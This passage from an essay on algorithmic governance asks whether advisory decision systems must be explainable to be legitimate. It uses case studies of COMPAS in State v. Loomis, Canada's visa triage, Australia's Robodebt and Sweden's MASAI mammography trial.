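The duties in the last four rows of the table still apply when a person makes the decision, which removes most of the incentive to add a nominal human. Article 86 may create a weaker incentive to do so. If it doesn't cover outputs that played only a subordinate role, an employer can say that the score was just one of many things the recruiter considered. A rejected applicant can't check that claim, so the employer should have to prove it with records of how often the score changed recruiters' minds.

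Even a rule that catches all reviewers who only rubber-stamp decisions would leave out some people whose claims were refused because of a score. Suppose officers in a hypothetical British benefits office refuse 97 of 100 flagged claims without opening the files. The law disregards their involvement, so Article 22C entitles all 97 claimants to information about the decision and a chance to contest it. Officers in a second office also refuse 97 of 100, but they read every page, have the power to overrule the score and sometimes do. Even so, 57 of the claims they refuse would have been approved without the score. These officers are probably involved enough to take their decisions out of Article 22C, in which case those 57 claimants have no right under that article to learn that a score was used, although their claims were reviewed more carefully.

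## Case reports: advisory systems in use

A score may change an official's decision even when the official reads the whole file and is free to overrule it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to decide whether a judge could use such a score at sentencing when its formula was secret. The sentencing score is one of four deployments that test different parts of the claim that advisory AI must be explainable to be legitimate. The others are a Canadian visa system with a readable model, an Australian debt scheme with a very simple rule, and an opaque tool that helps Swedish radiologists find breast cancer.

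### COMPAS and State v. Loomis

Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to Bradley's majority opinion in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the sentencing judge received a background report with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS rates people from one to ten on three kinds of risk, and Loomis scored high on all three. The background report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison.

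The prosecutor asked the judge to take the scores into account anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores, and imposed six years in prison and five under supervision. Loomis appealed, arguing that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information and that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula.

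Loomis could check the COMPAS report's list of 21 questions and answers about his past, including his 12 previous arrests, and point out mistakes. But Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, would not reveal how the software weighed the answers, so he couldn't challenge the weighting. The judge had the same report and knew no more than he did. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the court didn't know whether COMPAS had compared him with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

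The secrecy of the formula also kept the Supreme Court from finding out how COMPAS used gender. Loomis believed that it treated being male as a risk factor, while the state believed that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The majority didn't know who was right, but ruled that the use of gender was acceptable because it made the scores more accurate.

No justice dissented, but Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court's "lack of understanding of COMPAS was a significant problem". Lawyers for both sides could not answer most of the justices' questions about the tool, and the court had turned down Northpointe's offer to file a brief. (Stewart misattributes the phrase "a significant problem" to the court and takes it to describe COMPAS's opacity.) Abrahamson would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record whenever they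 used it.

The majority allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores, but not to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Judges may use a score when assessing whether an offender could be supervised safely in the community, as long as it isn't the determining factor, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Every report with a COMPAS score must also carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities, and that nobody has yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population.

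### Did the judge's discretion make up for the secrecy?

The majority relied heavily on the sentencing judge's statement at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without COMPAS. If he was right, the score did Loomis no harm, and an explanation of it would have been of little use to him. But the judge said this after Loomis had challenged the sentence, and he may have been sincerely mistaken. Nobody could check, because there was no record of what sentence he would have given before he saw the score.

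The judge also said that the score reinforced what he had already concluded from the crime and Loomis's history. But according to Northpointe's own guide, the scores rest largely on a person's criminal history, so the score may not have been independent confirmation. To avoid counting Loomis's record twice, the judge needed to know how much new information the score contained, and having discretion didn't give him that knowledge.

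The written warnings have a similar weakness. A judge learns from them that the scores may be unreliable, but not whether a particular defendant's score is too high or too low.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the ruling by saying that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it. This distinction seems hard to apply in close cases. Showing the judge a score is pointless if it may never change a sentence, but if it may, some defendants will get a different sentence because of a number that nobody in the courtroom can explain. The judge's discretion therefore made up for the secrecy in Loomis's case only if the score did not affect his sentence.

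Abrahamson cited a study in which a model that used only gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests did just as well as COMPAS. Much better predictions might have justified the secrecy, but Wisconsin could apparently have matched COMPAS with a tool simple enough to write on an index card.

### COMPAS since 2016

In the same month as the Loomis ruling, a New York board denied parole to a man who had spent 26 years in prison. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) reports that he had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, had a job waiting for him and had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. The board gave as its reason that COMPAS had ranked him "high risk", but neither he nor the board knew how COMPAS had produced that ranking. It would be harder here to argue that the score only confirmed what the board already thought, because so much of his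 prison record supported release.

A group of New York prisoners later got much further than Loomis had in examining COMPAS. They had committed their crimes as children, and they sued the parole board for denying them a realistic chance of release. One of them, L'Mani Delima, was 26 and had been convicted at 13. COMPAS gave him a high score for violence. The prisoners wanted to know whether COMPAS counted youth against them. *Flores v. Stanford* (2021) describes how the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York ordered Northpointe to hand over the formulas for two of its risk scales and the data behind them. Northpointe objected to letting the prisoners' expert, Cynthia Rudin, see them. She had said publicly that the company should go out of business. The court gave her access anyway, under strict confidentiality rules.

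The formulas were regression models, which a trained person can read. So COMPAS was opaque because its owner kept it secret, and a court order was enough to let an expert see it. The prisoners still couldn't see the formulas or discuss them with their lawyers. Northpointe pointed out that all but one of the named prisoners had favourable scores when the board refused them parole. A complete explanation of COMPAS would not have told those prisoners why the board kept them in prison.

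The court has not ruled on whether the board's use of COMPAS was lawful. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Flores v. Stanford*, the case was in mediation in May 2023. In *Predicting Future Criminals*, Lu (2025) writes that American precedent on such tools is still fairly limited and that Loomis provides the basic framework, although more than 60 jurisdictions use a risk tool before trial.

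There is a little evidence about how judges in Wisconsin use COMPAS scores. *Artificial Intelligence and Recidivism* (Loudermilk Bhatia, 2024), a student thesis, found that a person's COMPAS level may not correspond to the length of their sentence, and concluded that judges depart from the scores. But sentence length depends mostly on the crime, so a score could influence many sentences without matching their length. If judges do depart from the scores, that would be good news, because the state's Supreme Court told them not to base the length of a sentence on COMPAS. The thesis also recommends encouraging judges to explain how they reach their decisions.

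### Canada's visa triage

The Canadian government chose a model that people can read but told the public very little about its contents. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared official documents about the system with what visa applicants wrote on Reddit.

Canada's immigration department uses a system that sorts applications for temporary visas from outside the country by how complex they look. The system automatically finds some applicants eligible, and an officer then screens them for other problems. Only officers refuse applications, and the department doesn't tell them the system's rules or how it assessed a particular application, much as Britain's Department for Work and Pensions hides its fraud score from caseworkers. But a Canadian officer who has to decide whether someone is eligible can infer that the system didn't approve that person.

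Canadian departments have to fill in a questionnaire about systems like this one. It has 65 questions about risks and 41 about reducing them, but only nine of the risk questions call for a long written answer. The immigration department answered that its system was not difficult to explain. Reviewers from Canada's National Research Council agreed and praised the transparency of the model, a decision tree that puts each application through a series of simple tests. They also suggested experimenting with more complex models, such as neural networks, but the department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

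So the department may have given up some accuracy for explainability. But in its published answers it says little about which facts the tree tests, what makes an application complex or how the sorting affects what happens next. It mentions bias tests, audit trails and records of when officers override the system, but repeatedly notes that many of these materials aren't public. A member of the public can learn from these answers that somebody has checked the system, but can't check it personally, which falls well short of what Lazar asks for.

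The applicants on Reddit were mostly trying to work out what the department wanted. One described a friend who needed a transit visa for a layover of about four hours on the way to Japan. The friend had reported having C$1,500 for the stay. The refusal letter cited a paragraph of the immigration regulations and said his finances were insufficient for the purpose of the trip. "Is this not enough?" the post asked. Other users, guessing from their own experience, typically advised people to prove that they owned property or get a letter from their employer approving their leave.

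The letter gave a reason, which may well have been the true one, but it didn't state how much money would have been enough. So the friend couldn't fix the problem or show that the officer had made a mistake.

An officer wrote the refusal, and explaining the decision tree would not have told the friend how much money to show, so the algorithm is not to blame for this. Das and colleagues acknowledge that applicants rarely talk about algorithms. The applicants' complaints fit Jongepier and Keymolen's view that people are entitled to reasons whether or not a machine is involved.

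The evidence is also thin. Das and colleagues collected about 3,200 posts from five forums, but only about 160 (roughly 5%) were in the groups of discussions specifically about temporary visas. People who got their visas without trouble had less reason to post. Nobody, including the researchers, could match a post to what the system had done with that person's application.

The triage system is more likely to affect how long people wait. In one discussion, users noted that the official processing time had risen from around 210 days to over 390, and one of them had just received a visa after 270. Another user was pregnant and wanted her parents with her for the birth in November, but the department had refused their earlier applications, and she worried that another refusal would hurt their chances later. The department had answered on the government's questionnaire that the system would have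 "little to no impact" on people's rights and freedoms. But an applicant whose case the system treats as complex might wait months longer than others and never receive a sorting decision they could appeal.

Das and colleagues argue that the system mainly speeds up applications that were already easy. This may be true, but the system could also speed up difficult applications by leaving officers more time for them. The department could settle the question by publishing waiting times for each group.

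Applicants also wondered whether their nationality or an American visa affected their chances. The questionnaire covers bias testing for gender but contains little about nationality. Their suspicion is reasonable. Sales mentions a British Home Office tool that gave visa applications risk ratings, which significantly affected the outcomes. The Home Office agreed to stop using it in 2020 after campaigners attacked it as racist.

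### Robodebt

The income-averaging rule behind Robodebt, which the Australian government used from 2015 to 2019 to recover welfare payments, was easy to understand. If the average didn't match the income a person had reported, they had to explain the gap, often by finding payslips several years old. If they couldn't, the government used the average and sent them a bill.

The rule was unlawful because benefits depended on what people actually earned in each fortnight, so an average couldn't prove that anyone owed money. The government conceded this in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a former student. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

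A clear explanation in every letter to the 433,000 people affected would not have made the Robodebt debts lawful, because the government had no right to use the calculation behind them. Robodebt is therefore a real counterexample to the idea that explainability is *sufficient* for legitimacy.

As Vredenburgh points out, publicising the rule helped people contest their debts. But explanations reached people at different times, and some who received them did nothing. A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging didn't fit the law. The officials responsible therefore had access to both an explanation of the rule and a legal opinion against it.

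In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, went through the calculation in several cases and ruled that averaging couldn't establish a debt. The people in those cases won, but the government didn't appeal and the tribunal didn't publish rulings at that level, so hundreds of thousands of others didn't know about the decisions. This shows why an explanation's audience matters, since one that was good enough to win individual cases did almost nothing for the public for more than two years.

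If the government had used a neural network to estimate people's fortnightly income instead, campaigners would have found it much harder to describe the fault on a leaflet. But the legal argument would have been almost as easy, since a neural network's estimate isn't proof of what someone earned either. A lawyer would only have needed to know that the government was using an estimate, which is a fact about the whole system rather than the model's inner workings.

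Robodebt is a poor guide to advisory systems in one respect, because it largely replaced human judgment. Staff had usually investigated gaps between tax records and reported income before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, the person who received the letter had to do most of that work. A caseworker who read a seasonal fruit picker's file might have realised that the average was meaningless, but one instructed to apply it would have produced the same unlawful debt.

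### Breast cancer screening in Sweden

The best case for using advice that nobody can fully explain comes from medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a large randomised trial that compared AI-supported screening with Sweden's usual two readers per mammogram. The researchers were mainly interested in interval cancers, which screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one.

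AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* (2026) describes the design of the trial, which involved 105,934 women aged 40 to 74. For about half of them, a commercial AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* (2026). For the other women, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

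Unlike in the Swedish trial that Buijsman describes, the AI's marks could influence what the radiologist saw.

HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives the main result as 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. With about 53,000 women in each group, that is roughly 82 cancers compared with 93. A difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance, though AusDoc's headline calls it a 12% cut. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening is not meaningfully worse than reading by two radiologists, and it did.

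Some of the other results are more impressive. The ASCO Post reports that screening with AI reduced radiologists' reading by 44% and found 29% more cancers without raising the rate of false alarms. The medical reference service epocrates reports that specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly clears, was 98.5% in both groups. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever cause harm. But among the interval cancers, AusDoc reports 21% fewer large tumours and 27% fewer cancers of the generally more aggressive types, which suggests that at least some of the extra cancers were worth finding early.

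### What the doctors and patients could explain

A radiologist in the trial who called a woman back for more tests could normally show her which part of her mammogram looked suspicious. If a biopsy then found cancer, her doctor could explain the diagnosis without mentioning the AI. Neither explanation required anyone to know why the AI had given the mammogram a particular score.

It is harder to explain why one radiologist instead of two looked at the scan of a woman with a score of 4. If she found a lump a year later, she might ask why she hadn't had a second reader. The hospital could tell her that only scans with a score of 10 get two readers, and that this didn't lead to more missed cancers in a trial of over 100,000 women. She might find that unsatisfying, since the hospital couldn't tell her why her scan scored 4, but the trial result is an honest reason for the policy and better evidence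 than most medical policies have.

None of the main outcomes The ASCO Post lists for the trial concerned what women learned about the AI or whether they understood it, so the trial can't show whether women thought they were owed more of an explanation.

A hospital that refused to use scores it couldn't explain would have to go back to having two radiologists read every scan. Its radiologists would have far more reading to do and, if the trial is a good guide, would find fewer cancers. Some women would be diagnosed later because the hospital wouldn't rely on an unexplained score. This is London's accuracy objection supported by real figures, and a very strong argument against requiring an explanation of every output.

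This case is weaker against people who want only an explanation of the whole system. A hospital that follows this procedure can publish the rule about second readers, the trial that supports it and its own rate of missed cancers. That would provide most of the explanation Lazar thinks the powerful owe the public. He also has doubts about applying lessons from medicine to government.

The AI in the trial also partly explained its advice by highlighting suspicious areas. The highlights don't show why the AI found an area suspicious, but they show the radiologist where to look, and a trained person can check that quickly. In experiments on AI advice, this sort of explanation helps people most. No group of radiologists in the trial saw scores without highlights, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from the highlights, and a defender of explanation could cite the trial as supporting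 evidence.

### Comparing the four

| Case | Who decided | Who could explain the system | Who received an explanation of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS in Loomis | A judge who saw the score | Northpointe | Nobody in the case |
| Canada's visa triage | Officers, except for some automatic findings of eligibility | The immigration department | Government reviewers |
| Robodebt | Mostly software | Anyone who knew the averaging rule | The public, after campaigners publicised it |
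| MASAI | Radiologists who saw the AI's marks | Nobody, for individual scores | Doctors and the public, through the trial's results |

The most explainable of these systems did the most harm, and the one with the least explainable scores did the most measurable good. Little follows from this, because the cases were chosen for their differences and differ in many ways besides explainability. For example, the Australian government wanted money from the people it wrote to, while the Swedish hospitals and their patients both wanted to find cancers.

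Neither the sentencing judge who used COMPAS nor the radiologists who used the Swedish AI could say how their tool produced its scores. But Sweden tested its tool on more than 50,000 women in the programme where doctors would use it, whereas Wisconsin used COMPAS at sentencing before anyone had completed a study of how well it predicted reoffending there. COMPAS's developer had designed it for decisions about treatment and supervision, not for sentencing. Even someone who cares only about reliability, and not about explainability, should object to Wisconsin's use of COMPAS at sentencing.

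Case reports cannot show how often advisory systems go wrong, because people hear about failures far more than successes. Loomis is famous because he went to prison and appealed. The Wisconsin court also hoped that COMPAS would help judges keep low-risk offenders out of prison, but an offender who avoids prison thanks to a low score has no reason to appeal, so no higher court writes an opinion about the case.

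Case reports can mislead if failures are publicized more often than successes. Suppose, for example, that 1,000 agencies each use one advisory system and 50 of the systems fail badly. If half of the failures but only 1% of the successes become public, people will hear about 25 failures and nine or ten successes. They will probably conclude that most advisory systems fail, even though 95% work.

Failures can also stay hidden. In Stewart's collection of 168 disputes, the main obstacle was a lack of evidence in about three quarters of the cases, and a lack of any explanation in only about 7%. The 7% figure may understate the problem of opacity, because the worst cases are the least likely to produce a case report. As Stewart points out, people who never learn why they lost may not go to court at all.

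In medicine, the bias may instead be toward reporting successes. A successful trial of 100,000 women gets into *The Lancet* and then into the news, but a hospital that buys a disappointing tool and stops using it two years later probably doesn't publish anything.

Governments could understand their advisory systems better by investigating a random sample of them, whether or not anyone has complained. For each system, investigators could measure how much the advice changes decisions and ask the people affected what they had understood. They would learn about the systems that work and about failures that nobody was in a position to notice.
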